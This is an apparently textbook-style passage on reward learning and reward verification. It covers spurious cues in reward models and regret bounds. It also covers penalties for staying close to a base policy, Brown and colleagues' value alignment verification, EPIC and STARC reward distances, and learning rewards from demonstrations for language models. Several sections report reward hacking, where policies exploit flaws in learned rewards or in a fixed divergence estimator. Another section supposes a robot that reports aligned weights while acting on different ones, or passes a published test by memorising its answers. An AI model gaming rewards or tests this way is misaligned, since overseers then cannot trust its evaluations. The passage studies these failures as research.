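Whether a reward model learns from comparisons, demonstrations or validity labels, it can learn to reward any feature that accompanies good behaviour in the recorded trajectories, because that feature helps it fit the data. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, give the example of an agent that carries a glass of water across a grid. The water ripples while the agent moves and calms when it stands still. If every good trajectory goes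 straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success, and the model may learn to reward it. The agent can then earn that reward by stopping anywhere, without reaching the goal.

One important difference is that the kitchen classifier's output cannot exceed 1, so a wrong cue can make a bad path look as good as a good one, but not many times better. The models of Tien and colleagues add up a reward for every step, and that sum has no upper limit.

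### High accuracy, poor policies

Tien and colleagues used three main tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on the patient's arm. For each task, they trained an expert policy on the true reward and produced worse trajectories by replacing some or all of the expert's actions with random ones. They used the true reward to label which trajectory in each pair was better. The largest training set had 52,326 comparisons among 324 trajectories, and the test set had 1,770 comparisons among 60 other trajectories.

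They then trained a new policy from scratch for a million steps on each learned reward. Each pair of figures in the table gives the new policy's result first, then that of a reference policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | Held-out accuracy | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
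| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

The learned-reward column shows that the reference policy had a lower learned reward than the trained policy in all three tasks, so the learned rewards rank bad behaviour above good. If the problem had been that reinforcement learning failed to find a good policy, the reference policy would have had the higher learned reward.

The test was also fairly easy. If the six noise levels supplied equal numbers of trajectories, about 85% of the test comparisons were between trajectories with different amounts of random action. A model can get many of these right by distinguishing competent attempts from largely random ones.

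More data raised success in the Feeding task from 6% with 780 comparisons to 60% with the full set, but success in Reacher never exceeded 10%.

### How optimisation reaches the errors

The Reacher policy spins its arm very fast and ignores the target. In the training data, states with high reward had slightly higher angular velocity than others, and the reward model learned a small positive weight on velocity. This weight hardly affected the scores of the recorded trajectories, but the new policy could spin the arm much faster than in any of them.

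*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes such a reward as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is what people want and s is a spurious feature. Suppose α is 0.9 and both q and s lie between 0 and 1 in the training data, so the spurious feature adds at most 0.1 to a score. A new policy that raises s to 20 would score 2 even with q at zero, while a perfect trajectory without the spurious feature would score 0.9.

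In Feeding, the reward model learned the wrong function of a relevant feature, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. Most recorded trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon backward usually brought it closer. The model rewarded backward movement instead of closeness, and the policy moved the spoon past the mouth and even behind the patient's head.

A small calculation shows why high accuracy gives so little protection. Suppose a model scores 1,000 candidate trajectories on a scale from 0 to 10. It scores 990 of them correctly but gives a 12 to ten poor ones that deserve a 1. It still orders at least 98% of all pairs correctly, better than any of the models in the table. Picking a trajectory at random gives an overrated one 1% of the time. Drawing ten at random and keeping the highest-scoring one gives an overrated one about 10% of the time. With a hundred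 draws this rises to 63%, and a program that searches all 1,000 always selects one of the ten.

The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. If the model had underrated ten good trajectories instead, the search would probably have done almost as well, because it could still have selected a good trajectory that was scored correctly.

### Distractors, noisy labels and missing features

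Tien and colleagues varied three factors to see what makes the problem worse. The first was the number of distractor features, which are inputs that do not affect the true reward. Reacher's reward model receives 13 numbers, eight of them distractors such as joint angles and angular velocities. Performance improved almost steadily as the researchers removed these distractors. In Feeding, removing distractors did not help, because the main error there involved a feature that does affect the true reward.

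The second factor was label noise. One simulated labeller chose according to the noisy-choice formula with β = 1, which made about 3% of its labels wrong. Another gave slightly less weight to earlier rewards, a third skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor, and a fourth flipped 10% of its labels at random. Noise sharply lowered the quality of the resulting policies, but test accuracy stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data.

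The third factor was partial observation. In this test, Tien and colleagues hid the food from the Feeding reward model.

| Source of reward | Can the policy observe the food? | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that observes the food | Yes | 126.1 | 97% |
| Model that does not | No | −120.8 | 4% |
| True reward | No | 128.9 | 99% |

The last row shows that a robot can learn to feed someone without observing the food, provided that its reward depends on the food. The reward model that lacked information about the food learned to value a spoon near the mouth, and the policy brought the spoon there even after spilling the food. The first row's 97% is far above the 60% in the earlier table, although both models had all the relevant features. Results for the same task can therefore vary a lot with the set-up.

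HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, was a partial exception. With 7,140 or more comparisons, the learned reward was no longer clearly higher for the new policy than for the reference. With the full set, it was much higher for the reference, and the researchers attribute the new policy's poor performance to reinforcement learning. They think the task is easier because its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the model receives as an input.

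### When low error leads to low regret

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that a well-fitted reward can still produce a bad policy. In their simplest setting, an agent sees a situation and picks one option. The true reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and people choose between two options according to the noisy-choice formula. The standard method picks the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

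With n comparisons, the error of the fitted reward shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n). This error is the root-mean-square mistake in the predicted reward differences between the options people compared, so a mistake in a feature's weight adds nothing to it if the compared options never differed in that feature.

The second part of the result concerns a policy that always takes the option with the highest learned reward. For every number of comparisons n greater than 1, there are problems on which this policy's expected regret is at least 0.1. Low error therefore does not guarantee low regret. The theorem does not show that regret is this high on a typical problem.

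Suppose a data set has 10,000 options, and the model gives a reward of 2 to one whose true reward is 0. It scores all the others correctly, and the best of them has a reward of 1. The mean squared error is 4/10,000, so the root-mean-square error is only 0.02. But a policy that maximises the learned reward always takes the worthless option, so its regret is 1.

The model's error under the policy also depends on coverage, or how well the data represent the options the policy takes. Let K be the average, weighted by the policy's probabilities, of the ratio between the probability that the policy takes an option and that option's share of the data. The model's average error on the options the policy takes is at most √K times its root-mean-square error on the data. In the example, K is 10,000 and the limit is 100 × 0.02 = 2, which is exactly how much the model overrates the worthless option. If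 the policy takes an option that is absent from the data, K is infinite and there is no limit.

In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) use standard coverage arguments to turn bounds on prediction error into bounds on regret. They also compare fitting numerical ratings directly with fitting the differences between ratings. Neither approach is always more accurate for rewards that are weighted sums of features.

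A guarantee is possible again if the data cover every policy the search might choose, but that is hard to achieve. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains how pessimism relaxes this requirement. Suppose one path has an estimated reward of 0.8, give or take 0.05, from hundreds of trials, and another has an estimate of 1.0, give or take 0.9, from a single trial. A greedy program takes the second path. A pessimistic one compares the lower ends, 0.75 and 0.1, and takes the first. The pessimistic program needs good data only on the policy it is meant to match. Zhu and colleagues prove that a pessimistic version of their method has regret that shrinks like √(d/n). Their proof assumes known, fixed features, though, and a neural network may give no sign that an estimate has little data behind it.

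### Staying close to known behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, obtain a guarantee by limiting how far the new policy moves from an existing one, the base policy. They start from the correlation r between the learned and true rewards over the states and actions that the base policy visits. If the new policy raises the learned reward by g standard deviations, the true reward rises by at least

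(g − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r

standard deviations. Here χ² (chi-squared) is K − 1, calculated by comparing how often the two policies visit each state and action.

With r = 0.8, g = 0.46 and χ² = 0.25, the true reward must rise by at least (0.46 − 0.30)/0.8 = 0.2 standard deviations. With the same r but g = 1 and χ² = 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward could fall. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty based on χ² from the learned reward during training.

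The usual penalty for language models uses the KL divergence to compare the two policies' actions in each state. It can miss the effect of small changes that add up, such as slightly lower insulin doses that eventually take a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The table gives the true reward in four of the researchers' five environments, with the traffic and glucose rewards in thousands.

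| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Language model answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Only the language model used a learned reward, while the other proxies were hand-written, such as average speed in place of commuting time. For the language model, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The figures come from the best of several penalty strengths, which a developer without the true reward would find harder to identify.

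The guarantee prevents harm but does not ensure improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any correlation between 0 and 1, there are problems where a policy could improve both rewards but the formula never gives a positive number.

Tien and colleagues tried a KL penalty in Reacher, and it made the policy worse. They estimated the divergence with a network trained to distinguish old behaviour from new, and kept that network fixed. The policy learned to exploit the network's errors too. Laidlaw and colleagues keep retraining the equivalent network as the policy changes, which may explain part of the difference in results.

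### Looking for the wrong cue

One check is to calculate the gradient of the reward with respect to each input at each step, often displayed as a saliency map. In Feeding, the gradient for the spoon's position should change sign when the spoon passes the mouth. Tien and colleagues found that it stayed nearly constant, which explains why the spoon went behind the head. In Reacher, the gradient for velocity was small and looked harmless until they compared it with the range of velocities in the new policy. The check works best when each input has a name and someone knows what sign its gradient should have.

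Another check is to score trajectories that break a suspected correlation, as in the tests that added objects to a kitchen scene. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot that has to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training data for each task, the larger cube always had the same colour. The researchers then swapped the colours.

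| Input and task | Accuracy, same colours | Accuracy, swapped colours |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical state, picking up | 98% | 54% |
| Numerical state, pushing | 100% | 99% |
| Images, picking up | 83% | 17% |
| Images, pulling | 100% | 5% |

An accuracy of 5% means the model relied almost entirely on colour, while 54% is close to guessing. The pushing model stayed accurate even though colour had predicted every training label, so a model does not always learn the wrong cue when that cue correlates perfectly with the labels.

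The most direct check is to train a new policy on the learned reward and watch what it does. This can expose cues nobody thought of. If the policy behaves badly, comparing the learned reward for its behaviour with the reward for a good demonstration shows whether the reward or the policy training is at fault. The check takes a lot of time and computation, and on a real robot it may be dangerous. A good result also applies only to that amount of optimisation, since a stronger search might still find trajectories that the reward overrates.

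Researchers who have the true reward can also measure its distance from the learned one, but the result depends on which data they use. Tien and colleagues found that, in Feeding, a reward trained on noisy labels was closer to the true reward than one trained on correct labels when measured on the reward model's training data (0.136 against 0.165), but further away when measured on the states that the new policies visited (0.164 against 0.130).

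### Asking for reasons and collecting better data

Hwang and colleagues address this problem by asking people why they prefer one trajectory over another. A language model with fixed weights turns the reason, such as "the cube is larger", into a direction in a vector space. The reward model turns each trajectory into a vector in the same space and splits it into a part along that direction and a remainder. Training pushes the first part to explain the person's choice and the remainder to contribute equally to both trajectories' rewards.

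One reward model was trained on both picking up and placing, with the larger cube red in one task and blue in the other. When the colours were swapped, its accuracy on picking up was 60% if the training comparisons had no reasons attached and 82% if they did. It was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons. The opposite colours were probably essential, because if the larger cube had been red in both tasks, nothing in the method would have stopped the model from representing colour along the direction for "larger". The experiments were simulations in which a program supplied the reasons, and real people may give vague or mistaken ones.

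Chen and colleagues instead choose which trajectories to ask about. Their program picks the trajectory whose rank would give the most information about the reward, then inserts it into a sorted list, which yields comparisons with every trajectory already there. When the agent with the water glass also had to avoid lava, the average return rose from 8.7 to 17.7 over five runs, mainly because fewer runs learned the wrong goal, though the researchers call their statistical evidence "not particularly strong". Their program can only choose among recorded trajectories, whereas Roy and Huang's program constructs the trajectory it needs.

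New trajectories from the current policy should fill such gaps, since they show the states the policy reaches as it is optimised. Tien and colleagues added ten such trajectories in each of 50 rounds, but the policies still performed poorly. Two later methods apply related ideas to language models. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses the reward model to find examples of its own failures and then retrains it on them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model information about the policy's internal state so that it can adapt as the policy changes.

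Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, accept that the data may leave several rewards possible, and maximise performance under the worst of them. Their algorithm covers problems that involve choosing between two policies. This approach cannot always satisfy every possible reward. If the glass is on the right, for example, no path satisfies both "avoid glasses" and "keep right".

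### What held-out accuracy establishes

High held-out accuracy is good evidence that the model had enough data and capacity to learn the pattern in its training set rather than just memorise examples. Tien and colleagues used it to rule out ordinary training failures. High accuracy also supports using the model to sort new trajectories of the same kind, such as picking out failed attempts from a day's recordings, because sorting does not change the robot's behaviour.

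A reward model that has learned the wrong cue can still support some optimisation. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if a learned reward generalises well to the base policy's behaviour, it will correlate with the true reward on that behaviour, as their guarantee requires. The guarantee weakens as the policy moves away from that behaviour.

Accuracy is a poor way to choose between reward models if the test data differ from what the policy will face. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared reward models by how much they improved language models. Accuracy on RewardBench2, a general benchmark, correlated negatively with the improvement, while accuracy on the prompts used to train the policy was a substantially better guide. Similarly, in Hwang and colleagues' cube experiments, nearly all the reward models were accurate with the original colours, but their accuracy on scenes with the colours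 swapped broadly matched how well the resulting policies performed in those scenes.

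## A short test of whether a robot shares a person's reward function

Anyone who checks a learned reward by training a policy on it has to repeat the work for every new robot. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown and colleagues instead look for a short test that can be reused. A program prepares a small set of questions from the person's reward function, and any robot can then answer them. Roy and Huang's program asked a person questions to find out her rule, but here the person's reward is already fixed and the robot gives the answers.

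### What counts as aligned

Let V*(s) be the most reward, according to the person's reward function, that any policy can collect from state s onwards, and let V(s) be what the robot's policy collects. The robot is ε-value aligned if

V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε in every state s.

This condition limits the robot's regret from every starting point, including states it rarely visits. If ε is zero, the robot must act perfectly by the person's standards. Suppose the person assigns −1 to passing near the glass and −0.1 to each step. With ε = 0.5, the robot may waste four steps, which lowers its total reward by 0.4. It may not pass near the glass to save three steps, because that lowers the total by 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

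The tester sets limits on two error rates and looks for the fewest questions that keep both rates within those limits. The false-positive rate is the probability that a misaligned robot passes, and the false-negative rate is the probability that an aligned robot fails. In a kitchen, a false positive is usually worse because it allows a robot with the wrong priorities to work near the glass.

### Consistent rewards and aligned rewards

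Suppose on one table the robot can either move past the glass or take a clear path that is three steps longer. The table below compares the person with four robots, each following its own reward.

| | Weight for passing the glass | Weight per step | Cost of passing | Cost of three extra steps | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | −1 | −0.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | Clear path |
| Robot A | −2 | −0.2 | 2.0 | 0.6 | Clear path |
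| Robot B | −0.1 | −1 | 0.1 | 3.0 | Passes the glass |
| Robot C | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Either |
| Robot D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Either |

If the tester asks each robot which path it prefers, A agrees with the person and B does not. A's weights are double the person's, so A would agree with her on every other table too.

The consistent reward set of a policy contains all the reward functions under which that policy is optimal. For the policy "take the clear path", it contains the person's reward and those of robots A, C and D. But C and D could also take the path past the glass, because their rewards make both paths optimal. The all-zero reward belongs to the consistent reward set of every policy, so membership in the set doesn't guarantee that a robot will behave well.

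Brown and colleagues therefore define a narrower aligned reward set, which includes a reward only if every policy that is optimal under it is also optimal under the person's reward. This definition excludes C and D.

To check this without planning a route for each robot, the program compares every action a that is optimal for the person with every action b that is not. Let Φ(s, a) be the expected discounted total of each feature if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows the person's best policy. The robot's weights w′ must satisfy

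w′ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

for every such pair in every state. On the example table, and ignoring discounting, the clear path has one fewer pass by the glass and three more steps. The left-hand side is 1.4 for A, −2.9 for B and zero for C and D, so only A passes.

These inequalities are sufficient for exact alignment but not necessary. Suppose a second path of the same length avoids the glass but passes a plate, and the person doesn't care about plates. A robot with weights of −5 for the plate, −1 for the glass and −0.1 per step always takes the path with neither object, so it is aligned on this table. It still fails the test because it prefers the glass path to the plate path, which is also optimal for the person.

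### Asking for weights, values, preferences or actions

If the robot can report its weights, one question is enough. The program then checks the weights against the inequalities. Most of the inequalities are usually redundant, and linear programming can remove those beforehand.

If the robot can report only the reward of individual states, the tester can recover the weights by solving linear equations. With k features, this takes at most k well-chosen states. If the robot reports long-run values instead, the tester needs to ask more questions, because getting the reward of one state requires subtracting the discounted value of the possible next states. With two features and at most four possible next states, ten questions are enough.

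Each preference between trajectories rules out half of the possible weight vectors but doesn't reveal the weights themselves. The robot's answer about the three-step detour shows only that it would accept at least three extra steps to avoid the glass. A robot with weights of −1 and −0.3 gives the right answer but would refuse a five-step detour that the person would take. The person's limit is ten steps, so questions about detours of nine and eleven steps would determine the robot's limit much more precisely. The precision the tester needs depends on which detours the robot will face.

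Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observations can establish exact alignment when a robot reveals only its actions. For example, a robot that randomly passes the glass 1% of the time has about a 61% chance of behaving well 50 times in a row. Observations can still provide useful evidence. If a robot chooses well 300 times in the same state, a tester can be 95% confident that it chooses badly there less than about 1% of the time.

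The researchers tried three ways of picking states in which to observe an action. The first picks states where the best action is much better than the average action. The second picks states along trajectories that would be especially informative for teaching the reward to an IRL program. The third picks the states that produced the non-redundant inequalities.

### Grid worlds and a driving simulator

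In one grid world, the person's reward was 50 for reaching the goal, −1 for each ordinary cell and −50 for water. Two preference questions were enough to verify any rational robot. One checked that the robot would go to the goal instead of visiting more ordinary cells, and the other checked that it preferred ordinary cells to water.

Brown and colleagues then generated 50 random grids for each combination of grid size and number of features, and created misaligned robots from 50 randomly drawn reward functions. Tests based on weights or preferences caught every misaligned robot. Among the action tests, the one built from teaching trajectories was nearly perfect, while the one built from the inequalities needed fewer questions but passed more misaligned robots. The test based on important states grew with the size of the grid, even when the reward was just as simple.

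Accuracy in this experiment means one minus the false-positive rate. The experiment did not measure how often the tests reject aligned robots, such as the one that dislikes plates.

In the driving experiment, a program estimated the person's reward weights, so the tester did not need to know them. The program asked a simulated person to compare pairs of trajectories, then used her 10 to 100 answers both to estimate the weights and to build the test. It dropped questions where the estimated difference in reward was below ε, since an acceptable robot might get those wrong. The best tests were 100% accurate, and one of them needed only six of the original 100 questions. Collecting more than 50 answers improved accuracy very little.

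To score these tests, the researchers counted a candidate reward as aligned if it agreed with the true reward on every question in a pool of more than 1,000, excluding those too close to call under ε. Perfect accuracy therefore means that a six-question test predicted the result of a much longer test of the same kind, which is a real saving in questions. The researchers did not check the tests against how the robots drove, so the results are weaker evidence about behaviour on the road.

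A pilot study with real human preferences reached 72% accuracy on a set of candidate rewards chosen so that roughly half would be aligned. This was the highest accuracy across the values of ε the researchers tried. They supplied the preferences themselves and counted a reward as aligned if its best trajectory looked reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified" because it does not examine states that a reasonable policy rarely reaches.

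### Two environments for a whole family

A test designed for one environment may not work for another. Brown and colleagues prove that testing the robot in two specially built environments can be enough to cover every environment with the same states and true reward, even if the actions, their effects and the discount factor differ.

The construction first rescales the person's rewards so that her worst state is worth 0 and her best state is worth 1. In every other state, the robot can stay put forever or take a gamble that sends it permanently to the best state with some probability and to the worst state otherwise. Suppose a state is worth 0.6 to the person and the tolerance is 0.05. The robot should stay put in one environment, where the gamble succeeds with probability 0.55, and gamble in the other, where it succeeds with probability 0.65. A robot that does both must value the state between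 0.55 and 0.65.

The tolerance is ε(1 − γ)/2, so a tolerance of 0.05 corresponds to ε = 1 when γ is 0.9. With that discount factor, total rewards can range from 0 to 10, so passing the test guarantees that the robot loses at most a tenth of that range in any environment.

The test has only two questions, but each requires the robot's whole policy, so with 1,000 states the tester has to check nearly 2,000 choices. The proof divides by the difference between the robot's highest and lowest rewards, so it doesn't cover a robot whose reward is the same everywhere. Such a robot is indifferent between all actions and could pass both tests if it happened to break ties the right way.

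We could simulate a kitchen in which each state offers a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, but nobody can build a real one. The result is mainly useful for showing that checking a proposed reward can be much easier than learning one. In earlier theory on learning a reward by choosing environments, the number of policy questions needed grew logarithmically with the number of states.

### What happens when a premise fails

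The guarantees for questions about weights, values and preferences assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it always takes the best actions under its own reward. Suppose that robot A has a poor planner that never considers a path longer than the most direct one. It reports suitable weights and prefers the clear path when the tester shows it both, but then carries the shaker past the glass. The tester would discover the fault by observing the robot's actions, but that test would not prove exact alignment.

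Each feature must also have the same meaning for the person and the robot. A robot could have the person's weights, −1 and −0.1, but detect "near the glass" by checking whether its hand is over the left half of the table. It would pass every test based on weights and still carry the shaker into a glass on the right. Preference questions would reveal this mistake only if some of them showed a glass on the right.

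Brown and colleagues reply that features can be arbitrarily complex, including features learned by a neural network. Complex features help represent the person's reward, but they can be just as wrong as simple ones. More relevantly, they reply that other methods let a robot notice when its features cannot explain a person's input and ask for the missing feature. The robot would still need to receive input that conflicts with its current features to notice the problem.

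Truthful answers matter because a reported preference is evidence about behaviour only if the same reward produces both. A robot could report A's weights and act on B's. This can happen without deception, because a developer who trains a robot on a published six-question test may teach it only those six answers. Watching the robot act avoids relying on its reports, but *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a finite behavioural test gives no information about behaviour outside the conditions it covers.

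Finally, the person has to know her own reward. If she mistakenly writes −0.5 per step instead of −0.1, the three extra steps appear to reduce the total reward by 1.5, more than passing the glass does. Robot A would then fail the test and robot B would pass. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) replaces the single reward with a population of requirements, but its guarantees also don't establish whether those requirements capture what people intend.

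### Distances between reward functions

A researcher who has a reference reward can calculate how far a learned reward is from it, instead of giving the learned reward a pass or a fail. Subtracting one reward from the other would be misleading, because A's weights differ from the person's but still lead to the same choices.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first removes potential-based shaping. For each transition from s to s′, the program subtracts the average reward for leaving s and adds γ times the average reward for leaving s′, which cancels any shaping bonus up to a constant. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen sample of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is

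√((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. EPIC thus ignores shaping, multiplication by a positive number and the addition of a constant.

A short test can reveal differences between reward functions that watching a policy misses. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards on a small grid with a cliff. If the robot always moves as intended, both rewards lead to the same best policy, but if it sometimes slips, only one makes it keep away from the edge. The EPIC distance between the two rewards was 0.27.

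Because EPIC ignores constants, the sample for the pepper shaker task should include the robot resting at the goal, where the step penalty stops. Every step before the robot arrives has the same penalty, so without the resting state, EPIC would remove the penalty as a constant. Only the glass weight would remain, and robots A and B would both be at distance 0 from the person.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from optimising one reward instead of the other is at most

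16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward. Here K must be large enough that no transition is more than K times as common under either optimal policy as in the sample. The guarantee is loose. With K = 10, γ = 0.99, rewards of typical size 1 and a distance of 0.01, the regret is at most 160. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, it could never exceed 200 anyway.

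The researchers also built a reward, Mirage, that matched the true one everywhere except near a distant state, where it was higher than at the goal. The distances in the table were computed with two coverage distributions, and the last column gives the true reward earned by a policy trained on each reward.

| Reward | Distance, random behaviour | Distance, random and expert behaviour | True reward earned |
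|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from numerical reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

Random behaviour rarely reached the distant state, so Mirage looked better than either learned reward. Broader coverage revealed Mirage's flaw, but such coverage can include impossible transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that EPIC then relies on learned rewards outside their training distribution, where they may be inaccurate. The paper's alternative, DARD, uses information about which transitions are possible.

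### A guarantee in both directions

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) criticizes EPIC for measuring regret against the size of the reward instead of the difference between what the best and worst policies earn. A reward can contain large numbers even when that difference is small, so a regret that looks minor next to the reward's size can be as large as the robot's choices could make it.

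STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distances ignore differences in shaping and scale. They also ignore differences in how reward is divided among the possible next states, as long as the action's expected reward stays the same. For example, if an action spills pepper half the time, a reward of −10 for a spill and 0 otherwise is equivalent to a reward of −5 whether or not it spills. The method removes these differences, rescales both rewards and measures the distance between them.

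A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards put all policies in the same order. If the distance is small, switching to a policy that scores at least as high under the learned reward can lose only a small share of the range between the best and worst total true reward. If it is large, some such switch loses a large share. A large EPIC distance does not guarantee that such a switch exists.

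Zero distance is a stricter requirement than Brown and colleagues' exact alignment, which concerns only the best policies. A robot with weights of −1 and −0.3 is aligned on the table with the three-step detour, but it ranks some poor policies differently than the person does. This could matter if training stops before the robot finds the best policy.

STARC distances depend on how actions change the state, so a small distance on one table gives no guarantee on another where the same actions have different effects. EPIC's adjustment does not depend on these effects, but its guarantee still requires that the transitions used to compute the distance cover those in the new setting.

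Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random problems. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance calculated in the same way. In the continuous Reacher task, two equivalent rewards had an estimated distance of 0.90 instead of zero because of sampling noise, compared with 1.71 for opposite rewards. The estimates put the five rewards in the expected order but were too inflated to serve as regret guarantees.

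### When a person can supply the reference

Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that researchers rarely have a true reward to compare with outside benchmarks. In a simulation, the researchers have written the true reward themselves. They could also train a stand-in reward model on a large set of human judgements and compare cheaper models with it, but any mistakes in the stand-in would affect the comparison.

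For the pepper shaker, a person could plausibly supply the reference herself. With two features, she only has to decide how many extra steps avoiding the glass is worth. Her answer of ten fixes the ratio of the weights, and their scale does not matter.

Setting eight weights is much harder. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 reinforcement learning practitioners adjusted the weights of eight given features in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, to match one researcher's choices between 15 pairs of video clips. Five saw the total reward of each clip, and agents trained on their final weights landed on the pad in 20% of attempts on average. The other six also saw a score for overall agreement with the researcher, and their agents succeeded in 63% of attempts, but these participants still needed an average of 44 adjustments. The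 groups were small and the participants were matching someone else's preferences, but they were experts who already had the right list of features.

The agreement score is the trajectory alignment coefficient, which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) defines as a correlation between a person's ranking of trajectories and a reward function's ranking. It doesn't require a reference reward. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, if they agree on 12 of 15 pairs and disagree on 3, the score is 0.6.

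Comparing pairs is much easier for the person than writing a reward function, but the score covers only the pairs she has compared, so a reward for "keep right" could still get a perfect 1.

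## Language models: rewards from example answers, and an audit of them

Because helpfulness is hard to quantify, developers of language models often collect examples of good answers instead of writing a reward.

A language model takes a prompt, which is the text a user gives it, and produces a response. It produces the response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A demonstration consists of a prompt and an expert's response. The expert is typically a person, but Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that it is sometimes a stronger model.

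Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to make the demonstrated responses more probable. If the model gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, their product is 0.04, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that product, 3.2. The third token accounts for 2.3 of the loss, so training pushes hardest on that token.

SFT is a form of copying. During training, the model continues text that the expert wrote, but in use it continues its own text, so one mistake can lead to another. SFT also doesn't produce a score that a developer could inspect or apply to new answers.

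### Training the reward and the model in turn

Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, proposed learning a reward from the same demonstrations, an approach they call alignment from demonstrations. The demonstrated answers serve as good examples and the model's own answers as bad ones, so nobody has to write or label a bad answer. They derived an alternating scheme but avoided running it, because such training is unstable and expensive. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, did run one. Its basic form has four steps:

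1. Draw some prompts with their expert answers, and have the model answer the same prompts.
2. Adjust the reward model to score the expert answers higher and the model's own answers lower.
3. Train the language model to earn more of this reward, with a penalty for moving away from the model it started as.
4. Return to step 1 with the updated model.

Step 3 maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model π₀. The exact solution is

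π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y is the response and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. This resembles the noisy-choice formula, except that β now divides the reward and the starting model's probabilities multiply the result. Step 2 looks for the reward under which this solution makes the expert answers most probable. The gradient for the reward model's parameters is

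(1/β) × (average of ∇r over expert answers − average of ∇r over the model's own answers).

Suppose a prompt has only two answers, A and B. Experts write A 70% of the time, and the starting model writes it 20% of the time. With β = 1, the scheme settles when A's reward is 2.2 points higher than B's, because the trained model then also writes A 70% of the time. If the starting model already wrote A 70% of the time, the two rewards would be equal. The reward therefore measures how the experts differ from the starting model, not how good A is.

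Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Zeng and colleagues describe, does without a separate reward model. For an expert answer y and an answer y′ from the previous round's model πₜ, it minimises

−log σ(β log[π(y | x)/πₜ(y | x)] − β log[π(y′ | x)/πₜ(y′ | x)]),

where σ is the sigmoid function. An answer's reward is in effect β times the logarithm of how much more probable the new model makes it than the old one did.

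Cai and colleagues' own version, RARO, uses a critic that reads the expert's answer and the model's answer together, reasons in writing, and then either picks out the expert's or declares a tie. The table compares RARO with SFT and with reinforcement learning whose rewards come from a program that checks answers.

| Task and model size | SFT | RARO | Answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown: make 24 from four numbers (1.5 billion parameters) | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
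| DeepMath: general mathematics (7 billion) | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry: wins against the expert's poem (7 billion) | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

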